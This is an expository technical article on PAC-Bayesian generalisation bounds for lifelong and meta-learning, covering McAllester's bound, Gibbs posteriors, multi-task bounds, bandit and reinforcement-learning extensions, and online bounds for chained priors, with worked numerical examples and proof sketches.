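# PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Lifelong Learning When Each Posterior Is Built on an Earlier Approximation

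## What is a PAC-Bayes bound, and how does it differ from Bayesian inference?

PAC-Bayes bounds are results in statistical learning theory that give an upper limit on the expected loss of a trained predictor on new data. The most useful ones can be computed from the training data. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 term for guarantees that hold with high probability and up to a small error. "Bayes" refers to the two distributions over predictors in every bound, a prior and a posterior, though neither has to come from Bayesian statistics. In *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, Alquier (2024) traces the original bounds to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and McAllester in 1998, and links the recent interest in them to 2017, when Dziugaite and Roy successfully applied them to neural networks.

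In lifelong learning, or continual learning, a model learns tasks one after another without starting afresh each time. A popular Bayesian approach is to keep a distribution over the model's parameters and use the distribution left by one task as the starting point for the next. PAC-Bayes bounds rest on different assumptions from Bayesian inference and give a different kind of assurance, but the two are easy to confuse because a PAC-Bayes bound also compares a starting distribution with a final one and uses the same vocabulary.

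### Loss, data and distributions over predictors

In a spam filter, for example, a predictor h takes an e-mail x and returns a label h(x). The loss is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, though the theory below works for any loss between 0 and 1. The training sample S consists of m pairs of e-mails and labels. We assume these pairs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn independently from the same distribution D. The expected loss er(h) is the average loss of h on new pairs from D, which we can't compute because D is unknown. The training loss êr(h) is the average loss of h on the m pairs in S.

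PAC-Bayes theory deals with a distribution Q over predictors instead of a single predictor. A randomised predictor, called the Gibbs predictor, draws a new predictor h from Q for each input x and returns h(x). Its expected loss er(Q) and training loss êr(Q) are the averages of er(h) and êr(h) under Q.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, KL(Q||P), measures the distance between two such distributions. It is the average under Q of log(Q(h)/P(h)), which is zero when Q equals P and positive otherwise. If P spreads its weight evenly over M predictors and Q puts all its weight on one of them, the divergence is log M. If Q instead spreads its weight evenly over half of them, it is log 2. On a continuous set of predictors where P gives no single point any weight, the divergence is infinite if Q is concentrated on one point, which is one reason for using randomised predictors. Seldin (2026), in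 *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, interprets the divergence as the amount of selection that the data have actually driven. He compares older bounds, which depend on the richness of the whole set of predictors, to a buffet where customers pay at the door, and PAC-Bayes bounds to a restaurant where they pay on the way out for the dishes they took.

### McAllester's bound

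Pentina and Lampert (2014), in *A PAC-Bayesian Bound for Lifelong Learning*, give McAllester's bound in the following form. Fix a prior P before seeing the sample S. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampling of S, every distribution Q over predictors satisfies

er(Q) ≤ êr(Q) + √[ (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ) + log m + 2) / (2m − 1) ].  (1)

The probability is only over the draw of the training sample. With δ = 0.05, if we drew many independent training sets of size m, inequality (1) would fail for at most about one in twenty of them. For the rest, it holds for every Q at once, so the learner can inspect the data, try a thousand candidates and keep the best. We can't tell from the sample itself whether the inequality fails for it, and the 95% is not a degree of belief about this particular filter.

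Suppose that m = 10,000, the training error is 0.05, KL(Q||P) = 500 and δ = 0.05. The numerator is 500 + 3.0 + 9.2 + 2, or about 514, and the denominator is 19,999. The square root of the ratio is about 0.16, so the expected error is at most about 0.21. The value of the bound for one trained predictor is called a certificate. This certificate applies to the randomised predictor. For linear classifiers with a Gaussian Q, Pentina and Lampert use the fact that the single classifier at the centre of Q errs at most twice as often as the randomised one, so its bound would be about 0.42.

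Almost all of the penalty in this example comes from the divergence. With everything else fixed, it grows as follows.

| KL divergence | Penalty | Bound on expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 20,000 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

The bound in the last row is vacuous because it is greater than 1, the highest possible error rate. The bound reaches 1 at a divergence of about 18,000. For a balanced two-class problem, it passes 0.5, the expected error rate of random guessing, at a divergence of about 4,000.

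Neural networks reach such values easily. If prior and posterior are both Gaussian over the weights, with the same centre, and the posterior's standard deviation is half the prior's, the divergence is about 0.32 per weight. Some 57,000 weights are then enough to make the example vacuous, before the centre has moved at all. Alquier (2021), in the preprint *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works through a small network with about a million weights, each either +1 or −1, and 10,000 training images. Even with no training errors his formula gives a bound of about 5.9. (The preprint prints 13.58, apparently a slip; the bound is vacuous either way.)

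PAC-Bayes bounds can be non-vacuous for neural networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Dziugaite and Roy obtained bounds between 0.16 and 0.22 for networks whose actual error was around 0.03. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues later obtained a bound of 0.0279, with a test error of 0.02, by using part of the sample to build the prior and the rest to evaluate the bound. Some of the looseness also comes from the choice of inequality. Seldin's textbook starts from Seeger's version, which measures the gap between training and expected loss by a divergence instead of a difference. In the example, this gives a bound of about 0.15 instead of 0.21.

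### Why the bound is true

The proof must allow Q to be chosen after looking at the data, and it does this in two steps. The version below follows the short proof in *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010).

The first step is a change of measure. For any function φ of the predictor, and any Q and P,

average of φ under Q ≤ KL(Q||P) + log(average of exp φ under P).

This inequality goes back to Kullback and to Donsker and Varadhan, and it involves no statistics. It is useful because its right-hand side depends on Q only through the divergence. The rest is an average under P, which is chosen before seeing the data. Now let gap(h) be er(h) − êr(h) when that difference is positive and zero otherwise, and take φ(h) = (2m − 1) × gap(h)².

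The second step is concentration. For a fixed predictor h, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the gap exceeds s by exp(−2ms²), so the average of exp φ(h) over training samples is at most 2m. Because P does not depend on the sample, we can average over samples for each h first, and then over h. The average of exp φ under P therefore has a mean over samples of at most 2m. By Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ), the average of exp φ under P is at most 2m/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

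Together, these steps show that (2m − 1) times the average of gap² under Q is at most KL(Q||P) + log(2m/δ). The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, so dividing by 2m − 1 and taking the square root gives a bound on the average gap. This bound is very slightly stronger than inequality (1) because it has log(2m) in place of log m + 2. The theorem in Alquier's preprint has even larger constants, which raise the penalty in the example from 0.160 to 0.163.

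The requirement on the prior matters only when the two averages are swapped. If P depended on the same sample, the Hoeffding step would no longer apply to each h separately, and the proof would fail. Priors that depend on other data, such as data from earlier tasks, raise a separate question. Q can be chosen in any way, including by gradient descent, search or intuition.

### Two meanings of "posterior"

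In Bayesian statistics, the model, prior and data determine a single correct posterior. The analyst specifies a prior p(θ) and a likelihood p(S | θ), the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to the data S. Bayes' rule multiplies the two and rescales the product to sum to one. The reliability of the resulting probabilities depends on the model and prior. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) notes that when no value of θ describes the process behind the data (misspecification), Bayesian inference may give inconsistent estimates and understate uncertainty.

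A PAC-Bayes posterior is any distribution the learner chooses after seeing the data. No likelihood is needed, and the prior, which Seldin calls an auxiliary construction for deriving the bound, need not represent anyone's beliefs. A badly chosen prior can lead to confident but wrong conclusions in Bayesian inference, whereas in PAC-Bayes it makes the divergence large, so the bound still holds but may be too loose to be useful. PAC-Bayes does assume an i.i.d. sample and, in its basic form, a bounded loss. Inequality (1) also covers the Bayesian posterior, but Seldin notes that this posterior typically doesn't minimise the bound.

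The minimiser has a name. It is easiest to find for a relative of inequality (1) that Alquier's preprint takes from Catoni. For a loss between 0 and 1 and any number λ > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

er(Q) ≤ êr(Q) + λ/(8m) + (KL(Q||P) + log(1/δ)) / λ.

Only two terms on the right depend on Q, and the Gibbs posterior minimises their sum because the change-of-measure inequality becomes an equality for exactly this distribution. Its weights are each predictor's prior weight multiplied by exp(−λ × its training loss), rescaled to sum to one. The parameter λ sets how strongly the training data affect the posterior. If two predictors have equal prior weight and training losses of 0.05 and 0.06, then λ = 100 favours the one with the lower loss by a factor of 2.7, and λ = 1,000 by a factor of about 22,000.

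The Gibbs posterior is the exact Bayesian posterior when the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = m. In that case, λ times the average training loss is the sum of the negative log-likelihoods, and exponentiating minus that sum gives the likelihood. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) shows that minimising the bound therefore amounts to maximising the marginal likelihood, which Bayesians use to compare models. With the same loss but a different λ, the result is a "fractional" posterior, which gives the data more or less weight than Bayes' rule does.

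This coincidence is of limited use to a Bayesian for two reasons. First, the negative log-likelihood is generally unbounded, because a model can assign a probability near zero to something that then happens, so theorems for bounded losses do not cover it without extra work. Second, λ = m is a large value, which keeps the term λ/(8m) at 1/8 however much data arrive. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) notes a similar lack of convergence in the general PAC-Bayes theorem that earlier work had tied to Bayesian inference. In a problem with 100 candidate predictors, 10,000 examples and a uniform prior, the λ that gives the best guarantee is about 780, whereas Bayes' rule corresponds to λ = 10,000.

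### Updating one task at a time

Bayes' rule has a property that makes it attractive for lifelong learning. Suppose that datasets D₁, D₂, … arrive in order, one per task. Then

p(θ | D₁, …, D_T) ∝ p(θ | D₁, …, D_{T−1}) × p(D_T | θ).

In Bayesian inference, the posterior from one batch of data becomes the prior for the next. The learner multiplies this prior by the likelihood of the new data and rescales the result. It can then discard the old data. For example, suppose the prior over a coin's chance of heads is uniform, or Beta(1, 1). After 7 heads and 3 tails, the posterior is Beta(8, 4). Updating that on a second batch of 2 heads and 8 tails gives Beta(10, 12), the same posterior as a single update on all twenty tosses.

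Such a chain loses no information, and the order of the batches makes no difference. Adel (2025), in *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning*, treats this recursion as the foundation of the whole field. The recursion assumes that the datasets are independent of one another given θ, as *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) explains. It also assumes that one fixed θ accounts for all the tasks. If the coin changes between batches, we can still compute a posterior in the same way, but it won't correctly describe either coin.

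Updating is easy for the coin because multiplying a Beta distribution by the likelihood of some tosses gives another Beta distribution, which two numbers describe completely. A neural network has no such convenient family. Its likelihood is a complicated function of thousands or billions of weights, the rescaling constant is an integral over all of them, and a Gaussian prior does not stay Gaussian after one update. *Variational Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual workaround. After each task, the learner multiplies the old distribution by the new likelihood and replaces the product with the nearest member of a manageable family. From the second task onwards, the old distribution is itself one of these approximations.

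Several methods approximate a target posterior. Variational inference takes a family of distributions, such as independent Gaussians over the weights, and finds the member with the smallest KL divergence to the target. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and centers a Gaussian there, with its width set by the curvature of the log-posterior at that point. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps a single setting of the weights and adds a quadratic penalty for moving each one, scaled by an estimate of how much the fit to earlier tasks depends on it.

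The variational method is the most similar to the PAC-Bayes bounds. At task t, Nguyen and colleagues choose the distribution q_t that maximises the average log-likelihood of the new data under q_t, minus KL(q_t||q_{t−1}). Up to sign and scale, this is the objective that defines the Gibbs posterior, with negative log-likelihood as the loss, λ = m and the previous approximation as the prior. The resemblance alone does not give a valid bound, since the log-likelihood is unbounded and q_{t−1} comes from earlier data, nor does it show how approximation affects a bound's validity. Nguyen and colleagues' method reproduces Bayes' rule only if the exact posterior belongs to the chosen family at every step, and they warned that errors from repeated approximation might accumulate and cause the model to forget old tasks.

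Reward models are a practical case for this kind of updating. A reward model learns to score outputs from comparisons in which people pick the better of two, and developers use the scores to train another model or select its behaviour. Developers retrain the reward model as new comparisons arrive because optimising the other model for higher scores leads it to produce outputs unlike those people first compared, and because people's standards can change. If developers keep a distribution over the reward model's weights and carry it forward, each batch of comparisons takes the place of a task in the recursion above.

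## What do lifelong-learning bounds promise about a task not yet seen?

Inequality (1) applies only to new examples from the distribution that produced the training sample, not to a different task. Pentina and Lampert obtained a bound on the loss for tasks that have no data yet by asking how well a learner can choose its prior. A prior close to the eventual posterior keeps the penalty in (1) small. The learner can't use the task's own sample to choose such a prior, but it can use information from earlier tasks.

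### The task environment

Earlier tasks are informative about later ones only if they are related. Pentina and Lampert took their model of this relation from Jonathan Baxter, who published it in 2000. A task environment is an unknown probability distribution over tasks. The learner observes n tasks drawn i.i.d. from this distribution and, for each task i, a sample S_i of m_i examples drawn i.i.d. from the task's own data distribution D_i. All tasks share inputs, outputs, a set of predictors and a loss between 0 and 1. For spam filters, the environment could be a population of users, each with their own mail and their own idea of spam, and a new task would be to learn a filter for a new user.

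The learner solves every task with the same deterministic algorithm, Q(S, P), which takes a sample S and a prior P and returns a posterior. Since the algorithm never changes, the prior is the only thing the learner can carry over to new tasks.

Pentina and Lampert treat the prior as random. Before seeing any data, the learner fixes a hyperprior 𝒫, a distribution over possible priors. After seeing the n samples, it chooses a hyperposterior 𝒬, another distribution over priors, which should favour those that worked well. With eight candidate priors, a uniform hyperprior and a hyperposterior that puts all its weight on one candidate, KL(𝒬||𝒫) is log 8, about 2.1. For neural networks, the candidates might be Gaussians over the weights, and 𝒬 a distribution over their means.

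The transfer risk er(𝒬) measures how good the hyperposterior 𝒬 is. We draw a new task from the environment, a training sample S for that task, and a prior P from 𝒬, then run Q(S, P) and average the resulting predictor's loss on new examples over all these draws. A bound on the transfer risk therefore applies only to the learner after it has trained on the new task, and it limits only the average loss across tasks. A transfer risk of 0.2 could mean a loss of 0.2 on every task, or a loss of 1 on a fifth of tasks and 0 on the rest. Markov's inequality implies that at most 40% of tasks have an expected loss of 0.5 or more, but we cannot tell from the bound whether the next task is one of them.

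### Pentina and Lampert's theorem

The transfer risk depends on unknown distributions. The learner can compute a counterpart, the empirical multi-task risk êr(𝒬), by training on each of the n samples from a prior drawn from 𝒬 and averaging the training losses. Write Q_i for Q(S_i, P), and m̄ for the harmonic mean of the sample sizes. With probability at least 1 − δ over the tasks and their samples, every hyperposterior 𝒬 satisfies

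er(𝒬) ≤ êr(𝒬) + (1/√n) × [ KL(𝒬||𝒫) + log(2/δ) + 1/8 ]
  + (1/(n√m̄)) × [ KL(𝒬||𝒫) + Σ_i average of KL(Q_i||P) under 𝒬 + log(2/δ) + n/8 ].  (2)

The first bracket accounts for having seen only n tasks from the environment. It grows as the hyperposterior moves away from the hyperprior, just as the penalty in (1) grows as the posterior moves away from the prior. The second bracket accounts for having seen only finitely many examples of each task. Its main part is the sum of each task posterior's divergence from the shared prior, so it is small when one prior lies close to good solutions for all the tasks.

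Suppose there are 400 tasks with 10,000 examples each, the learner has picked one of eight priors, each task's posterior has a divergence of 5 from that prior, and δ = 0.05. The environment term is then 0.29 and the within-task term 0.05. Unlimited data for each of the 400 tasks would remove only the within-task term, because the learner would still have seen just 400 tasks. Unlimited tasks with 10,000 examples each would remove the environment term, but the within-task term would stay at about 0.05, because it tends to the average divergence divided by √m̄, plus a small constant. Training performance is therefore guaranteed to converge to performance on new tasks only if both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task grow.

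Everything on the right-hand side of (2) is observable, so the learner can choose 𝒬 by minimising it. Pentina and Lampert did this for linear predictors, with ridge regression pulled towards the prior's mean as the fixed algorithm. They tested the learned priors on land-mine detection in 29 regions, exam scores in 139 London schools and 49 image-classification tasks. In each case they held some tasks back as "future" ones and repeated the experiment 100 times. The results were similar to those of existing transfer methods and, with enough observed tasks, better than learning each task separately. The experiments are evidence that minimising (2) finds useful priors, but they don't show how tight the bound is, because Pentina and Lampert reported prediction accuracy on the held-out tasks and gave no values of the bound.

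### The two stages of the proof

The proof uses an intermediate quantity, the expected multi-task risk, which is the average expected loss on the n tasks already observed. It first bounds the gap between this quantity and the transfer risk, then the gap between this quantity and the training losses.

In the first stage, each task together with its sample counts as a single observation. For a fixed prior P, the expected loss of Q(S_i, P) on task i is a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that observation. The n numbers are therefore independent draws whose mean is the transfer risk of P. The proof in the previous section then applies, with priors in place of predictors and tasks in place of examples. The change of measure now adds the term KL(𝒬||𝒫), and the concentration step works because independence lets us multiply the bounds for the n tasks. This stage fails with probability at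 most δ/2.

The second stage pools the examples from all tasks. For fixed predictors h_1, …, h_n, these examples are independent, and it doesn't matter that they come from different distributions. The reference distribution draws a prior from 𝒫 and then all n predictors from that prior. The learner's distribution draws a prior from 𝒬 and then each h_i from Q_i. The divergence between the two equals KL(𝒬||𝒫) plus the sum of the average task divergences, which gives the second bracket in (2). This stage also fails with probability at most δ/2, so the bounds from both stages hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

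### Tighter bounds and weaker assumptions

Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, kept the first stage in outline and changed the second. They apply a single-task bound to each task separately and then combine the n statements. The result is

er(𝒬) ≤ êr(𝒬) + (1/n) Σ_i √[ (KL(𝒬||𝒫) + average of KL(Q_i||P) under 𝒬 + log(2nm_i/δ)) / (2(m_i − 1)) ]
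  + √[ (KL(𝒬||𝒫) + log(2n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ].  (3)

Each task now enters with its own sample size. In (2), one task with 10 examples and another with 1,000 count as two tasks with about 20 each, so the large task's extra examples help little. The divergences are also now under a square root, which they are not in (2). The table compares the penalties in the example above for different numbers of tasks and examples.

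| Tasks | Examples per task | Pentina and Lampert: environment | Pentina and Lampert: within task | Amit and Meir: environment | Amit and Meir: within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 1.86 | 0.006 | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| 400 | 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 400 | 100 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 | 100 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.36 |

The advantage of (3) over (2) increases with the divergence between the posteriors and the prior. If each task's posterior has a divergence of 50 from the prior instead of 5, then with 400 tasks and 10,000 examples the within-task term is 0.50 in (2) and 0.06 in (3). When the posteriors are very close to the prior, (2) has the smaller within-task term, about 0.001 against 0.03. Because (3) combines n separate statements, n appears inside its logarithm, and its within-task term rises from 0.33 to 0.36 in the last two rows as tasks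 are added.

Amit and Meir turned (3) into a training procedure for neural networks, with a Gaussian hyperposterior over the parameters of the prior. The procedure optimises the prior and all n posteriors jointly, so it needs every task's data at once. They note that "lifelong learning" often refers to tasks arriving one after another, which is not their setting. Pentina and Lampert's theorem also needs all the data at once, although their paper's title mentions lifelong learning, because the learner must return to all n samples to evaluate êr(𝒬) for a new 𝒬.

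*Fast Rate Bounds for Multi-Task and Meta-Learning with Different Sample Sizes* (2025) notes that the standard multi-task bound still uses the harmonic mean of the sample sizes, and aims for faster rates when tasks differ in size. A fast rate means that the gap shrinks roughly as 1/m when training losses are near zero, compared with 1/√m for the bounds above. For a single task with 10,000 examples, no training error and a divergence of 50, a fast rate lowers the bound from about 0.05 to about 0.006. Following 2024 work by Zakerinia and colleagues, the paper also lets the learner choose a distribution over whole learning algorithms instead of fixing one algorithm, so the learner can transfer more than a prior. PACOH, which Rothfuss and colleagues published in 2021, is another PAC-Bayes approach to meta-learning.

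The assumption that tasks are i.i.d. is harder to defend than the choice of inequality, because a company's users may change from year to year and one task may lead to the next. In *Lifelong Learning with Non-i.i.d. Tasks*, Pentina and Lampert (2015) relaxed the assumption in two ways. They first allowed tasks from a single environment to depend on each other, and proved a theorem that directly generalises the i.i.d. result. They then allowed the environment to change over time. A single good prior may not exist in that case, so the learner instead chooses a transfer procedure, a rule for carrying information from earlier tasks to later ones. They proved a bound for this case too and used it on a toy example to identify a helpful rule. Some assumption about how the environment changes is unavoidable, since a procedure that worked for past transitions is useful only if future transitions resemble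 them.

### Bandits and reinforcement learning

In all of these settings the training data exist independently of the learner. When the learner acts, its earlier experience influences which data it collects. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest such case in *PAC-Bayesian Lifelong Learning For Multi-Armed Bandits*. A multi-armed bandit is a set of actions with unknown average rewards. In each round the learner picks one action and sees only that action's reward. Flynn and colleagues draw the tasks i.i.d. from an environment, but the choice of actions in task i depends on everything observed in tasks 1 to i − 1, so the data sets are not independent.

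Flynn and colleagues' bounds are lower limits on the average reward in a new task. They require the extra assumption that, for any given prior, the expected reward doesn't fall from one task to a later one. This amounts to assuming that the learner's way of collecting data doesn't get worse. The bounds also contain a term c_n, the largest gap over all priors between the average reward expected given the data seen so far and the average reward expected before seeing any data. This term is hard to compute. Flynn and colleagues assume that it shrinks toward zero as tasks accumulate, and they set it to zero in the values they report.

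Flynn and colleagues ran up to 100 tasks of 20 rounds each, with rewards of 0 or 1. In the first environment, two of ten actions had an average reward of 0.8 and the others 0.2. The second had four good actions among twenty, and the third had twenty actions with more varied rewards. The comparison method used the average of all earlier posteriors as the next prior. The last column of the table is the average reward from choosing actions uniformly at random, which follows from how they built the environments.

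| Environment | Averaging earlier posteriors | Best PAC-Bayes method | Lower bound on reward | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.238 | 0.32 |
| 20 actions | 0.720 | 0.796 | −0.071 | 0.32 |
| 20 varied actions | 0.626 | 0.715 | below 0 | 0.35 |
| 20 varied actions, informative hyperprior | – | 0.797 | 0.339 | 0.35 |

The bounds worked well as training objectives but gave weak guarantees. A lower bound below 0 is vacuous, and both positive values are smaller than the reward of random choice, even with c_n set to zero. The settings with the best bounds did not earn the highest rewards, so choosing settings by the bound would have lost some reward.

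In *Statistical Guarantees for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning using PAC-Bayes Theory*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study reinforcement learning, where an action affects both the immediate reward and the situations the learner meets afterwards. Their algorithm, EPIC, keeps a distribution over policies (rules for choosing actions) and starts each new task from it. After every N tasks, EPIC updates the distribution using only those N tasks, moves the prior some way towards the result and clears its memory. This is closer to chained updating than anything in the 2014 theorem.

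After K tasks, the theorem bounds an average over the K tasks already met, with each batch scored under the policy distribution the learner held when that batch arrived. A guarantee for task K + 1 would need a further assumption connecting it to the others. The gap between expected and training loss shrinks as K to the power −3/8, for one choice of a free parameter, but the constants are large. With N = 25, the value Zhang and colleagues recommend, and K = 2,000, the longest run in their experiments, one of the two penalty terms is already 0.58H. Here H is the number of steps in a task, and each step earns at most 1, so the total reward in a task can't exceed H.

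The other penalty term has in its denominator the smallest non-zero probability that any policy distribution gives to any event. The practical version of EPIC uses Gaussian distributions, under which events can have arbitrarily small positive probabilities, so the denominator is zero and the penalty infinite. The proof and the algorithm also update the prior differently. The proof gives the new policy distribution a weight of 1 − λ, whereas the algorithm gives it a weight of λ. As λ shrinks over time, the prior in the proof catches up with the policy distribution, while the prior in the algorithm gradually stops moving. It is therefore hard to treat the theorem as a guarantee for the system that Zhang and colleagues tested.

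The system earned more reward than earlier lifelong-learning methods, including EWC, in most settings. It was tested on 1,000 or 2,000 simulated control tasks with varying gravity, body shape or direction of movement. Its results depended moderately on λ. On a simulated running robot with varying body parts, the final reward was 162 with λ = 0.84, 192 with λ = 0.90 and 174 with λ = 0.94. The divergence penalty also made learning faster and more stable.

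### Approximation within a task and between tasks

Inequality (2) places no condition on how the algorithm Q(S, P) computes a posterior. The algorithm may run variational inference and return a Gaussian that only roughly matches the Gibbs posterior or the exact Bayesian posterior. The bound then uses the Gaussian's own training loss and divergence. If the approximation is poor, one or both of these will be larger than necessary, so the bound will be looser but still valid. Pentina and Lampert's experiments use an approximate posterior of this kind for each task, a Gaussian of fixed width around the ridge-regression solution.

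The theorem requires that the same sample and prior always lead to the same posterior. Neural-network training involves random choices, so Amit and Meir assume that it converges to the same solution each time. A milder fix is to count the random seed as part of the task's data, provided the learner draws a new seed for each task.

The hyperposterior can also be approximate, because (2) and (3) hold for every 𝒬. One of Flynn and colleagues' methods restricts 𝒬 to Gaussians and computes its divergence exactly, so the bound is evaluated for the distribution actually used. Their other method draws samples that approximately follow the best possible hyperposterior, but evaluates the bound with a formula for that ideal distribution. The computed bound therefore doesn't account for any difference between the sampled distribution and the ideal one.

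In chained updating, task i starts from the posterior of task i − 1, so its result depends on S_1, …, S_{i−1} as well as on S_i. The losses on the n tasks are then no longer independent draws, so the first stage of the proof fails, whether the posteriors are exact or approximate.

The independence matters because one unlucky sample can affect every later task in a chain. Suppose that one chain in ten starts with such a sample and has a loss of 0.5 on every later task, while the other nine have a loss of 0.1. The average over chains is 0.14. Someone who observes a single chain would see a loss of either 0.1 or 0.5 throughout, and observing more tasks would not bring their average closer to 0.14. Flynn and colleagues' c_n would stay at 0.04 on a chain with a loss of 0.1, so their assumption that it fades would be false.

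The second stage also has a problem because its reference distribution uses one prior for all the tasks, drawn from a hyperprior fixed before any data arrive. Other PAC-Bayes bounds allow each prior to depend on earlier tasks, but they generally apply to the loss on the tasks in the sequence rather than to the transfer risk.

A learner that has kept all n samples can still apply (2) to the end of a chain. It centres a hyperposterior on the chain's last posterior, retrains on each of the n tasks using priors drawn from that hyperposterior, and puts the new training losses and divergences into the bound. It cannot reuse the losses recorded along the chain, because each of them came from a different prior. With a Gaussian hyperprior over the prior's mean, KL(𝒬||𝒫) grows with the square of the distance between the chain's end point and the hyperprior's centre, so the bound may be vacuous if that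 distance is large. The procedure also requires n additional training runs and all of the old data, which the Bayesian recursion was meant to let the learner discard.

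## What can be guaranteed when each posterior becomes the next prior?

Chained updating makes the results on different tasks depend on one another, so the earlier proof of a bound on the transfer risk no longer applies. The average loss on the observed tasks can still be bounded. Haddouche and Guedj (2022), in *Online PAC-Bayes Learning*, proved such a bound for data that arrive one example at a time, and it extends to whole tasks with one small change.

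### Priors that depend on the past

McAllester's bound requires a prior chosen before seeing the sample. In a chain, the learner chooses each prior before seeing the current data but after seeing all the earlier data. Haddouche and Guedj call a sequence of such priors P_1, P_2, … an online predictive sequence. Each P_t may depend only on data from before step t, which makes it a predictable prior, and P_1 depends on no data. They also require P_t to give zero probability to any set of predictors that had zero probability under P_{t−1}. Gaussians with positive widths meet this condition, but if a prior puts all its probability on a single setting of the weights, every later prior must be identical to it.

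At step t, one example z_t arrives. Write er_t(h) for the expected loss of predictor h on this example given everything that happened before step t, and êr_t(h) for its loss on the example that did arrive. As before, er_t(Q) and êr_t(Q) are averages under Q. For a loss between 0 and 1, any λ > 0 fixed in advance and any online predictive sequence of priors, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t er_t(Q_t) ≤ Σ_t êr_t(Q_t) + (1/λ) × [ Σ_t KL(Q_t||P_t) + log(1/δ) ] + λT/2,  (4)

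where the sums run over T steps.

The theorem has no condition on how the examples are related. For instance, a spammer might study which e-mails a filter let through yesterday and write today's accordingly. Today's e-mails then depend on yesterday's data and on the filter, but (4) still holds. The posterior Q_t can also come from any algorithm, even one that uses data from after step t. In chained updating, however, Q_t is also the prior P_{t+1}, so it can't use anything later than z_t.

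The theorem does not require independence because er_t is conditional on the past. In the earlier example of an unlucky first sample, nobody could learn the average over chains from a single chain. Inequality (4) instead concerns the chain the developer ran. If that chain is the unlucky one, the left-hand side is about 0.5 per step, and the observed losses will reflect this.

### Multiplying the steps together

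The proof adapts the two steps in the proof of McAllester's bound, a change of measure and a concentration inequality. For a fixed predictor h, let d_t(h) = er_t(h) − êr_t(h). Given the past, d_t(h) has mean zero and lies in an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the average of exp(λ d_t(h)) is at most exp(λ²/8).

Let A_t be the average of exp(λ d_t(h) − λ²/8) when h follows the prior P_t. The past determines P_t, so we can average over the new example for each h separately and then over h, which shows that A_t has a mean of at most 1 given the past. Only this step requires the prior to be predictable. If P_t depended on z_t, it could put more weight on predictors that happened to do well on z_t, and the mean of A_t could exceed 1.

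We multiply the A_t to get M_T = A_1 × A_2 × … × A_T. After the first T − 1 steps, M_{T−1} is known, and the expected value of M_T given those steps is at most M_{T−1}. The same is true at every earlier step, so M_T has a mean of at most 1. By Markov's inequality, M_T is at most 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

Finally, apply the change-of-measure inequality at each step. For every Q_t,

λ × (average of d_t under Q_t) − λ²/8 ≤ KL(Q_t||P_t) + log A_t.

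The last terms sum to log M_T over t, which is at most log(1/δ). Dividing by λ gives (4), with λT/8 in place of λT/2. The term in (4) is four times as large because Haddouche and Guedj use a looser form of Hoeffding's lemma.

A cruder approach applies an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound at each step with failure probability δ/T and adds up the results. Haddouche and Guedj include this version for comparison. Its penalty contains log(T/δ) at every step, whereas (4) contains log(1/δ) once for the whole sequence. Over 10,000 steps with δ = 0.05, the penalty is at least 2.5 per step for every choice of λ, even if each posterior equals its prior. Multiplying the steps together, as in (4), lowers this minimum to 0.012.

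Haddouche and Guedj warn that their theorem covers one sequence of posteriors at a time, and leave a uniform version as an open problem. The derivation above removes this restriction for a given sequence of priors, because M_T doesn't involve the posteriors. A learner can therefore try many candidates for Q_t on the current data and keep the best. It can't rerun the chain from the first step with better settings after seeing all the data, because the new priors would then depend on the data used to evaluate them. It can run ten chains side by side and choose one at the end if δ/10 replaces δ.

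### The training bound and the test bound

Haddouche and Guedj derive two bounds from (4) that evaluate the learner at different times. In the training bound, Q_t is the distribution after the update on z_t. It bounds the expected loss on a fresh example from the same step, which limits how much the update has overfitted z_t. It includes the divergence between each new distribution and the prior.

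In the test bound, the learner must predict each z_t before seeing it. The distribution it predicts with is fixed before z_t arrives, so that distribution can serve as both P_t and Q_t. Every KL term is then zero, and with the best λ the average penalty in Haddouche and Guedj's version is √(2 log(1/δ)/T). For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this is about 0.024 for a model of any size. If a network makes errors on 8% of examples as they arrive, its expected error, averaged over the same steps, is at most about 10.4%.

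Only the training bound leads to an update rule, which is to choose the distribution that minimises the bound's right-hand side at each step. This distribution is the Gibbs posterior for the loss on z_t. If each such posterior becomes the next prior, the result after T steps is the original prior multiplied by exp(−λ × total loss). Exact chained updating therefore gives the same result as using all the data at once, as in the Bayesian recursion. Haddouche and Guedj also show that restricting the distributions to Gaussians of fixed width and replacing the loss with a linear approximation turns the update into online gradient descent with step size λ.

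They also prove versions for a single predictor drawn at each step, instead of the average over Q_t. These versions are closer to practice, where people usually deploy one set of weights. The penalty in the test bound grows only by a constant factor.

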